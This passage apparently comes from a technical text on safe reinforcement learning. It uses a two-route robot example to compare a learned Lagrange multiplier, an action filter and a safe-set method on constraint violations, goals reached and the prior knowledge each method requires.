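The robot with two routes illustrates the differences. The hazardous route yields 20 goals with 60 contacts, and the detour yields 12 goals with 10 contacts. The best feasible mixture of the two yields 14.4 goals at the limit of 25 contacts.

A learned multiplier that starts at zero needs no prior knowledge, but in the earlier calculation with RCPO's update rule, three of the first six policies broke the limit. The six policies averaged 35 contacts. Individual policies keep breaking the limit even though the long-run average meets it.

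An action filter needs information about how each action changes the robot's distance to every hazard. Suppose the filter has this information and blocks every contact from the first episode on. The robot then can't take the hazardous route or use any of the 25 contacts that the limit allows. It has to slow down on the detour, which might reduce the number of goals it reaches to 10.

A safe-set method needs the detour policy and a valid upper bound on the cost of the hazardous route. If the bound is 100 contacts, a policy that takes this route with probability $p$ has a worst-case cost of $10 + 90p$. The method can certify any $p$ up to 1/6, where the policy averages 13.3 goals and 18.3 contacts. As the robot gathers data, the bound might fall to 62, which raises the permitted probability to 0.29 and the averages to 14.3 goals and 24.4 contacts. No policy exceeds the limit on expected cost,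 but the robot makes 60 contacts in one episode out of six at first and in more than one out of four later.

| | Learned multiplier | Action filter | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early policies over the limit | 3 of the first 6 | None | None |
| Average contacts at first | 35 | 0 | 18.3 |
| Prior knowledge | None | Effect of each action on hazard distance | A safe policy and a valid cost bound |
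| Goals after training | 14.4 on average | 10 | 14.3 |

A filter can have a higher return than a soft method. On Goodall's second obstacle task, the shield's return was about 50% higher than CPO's. The filter's return is low in the two-route example because the best policy there makes contacts that are within the limit but that the filter blocks.

The zeros in the table also depend on correct prior knowledge. If the filter misses one in twenty of the contacts it should block on the detour, the robot makes one contact every two episodes. If several neural networks all wrongly predict that the hazardous route causes at most 40 contacts, the safe-set method certifies a policy that takes this route with probability 0.5. That policy averages 35 contacts, so the robot breaks the limit in its first certified step beyond the detour.
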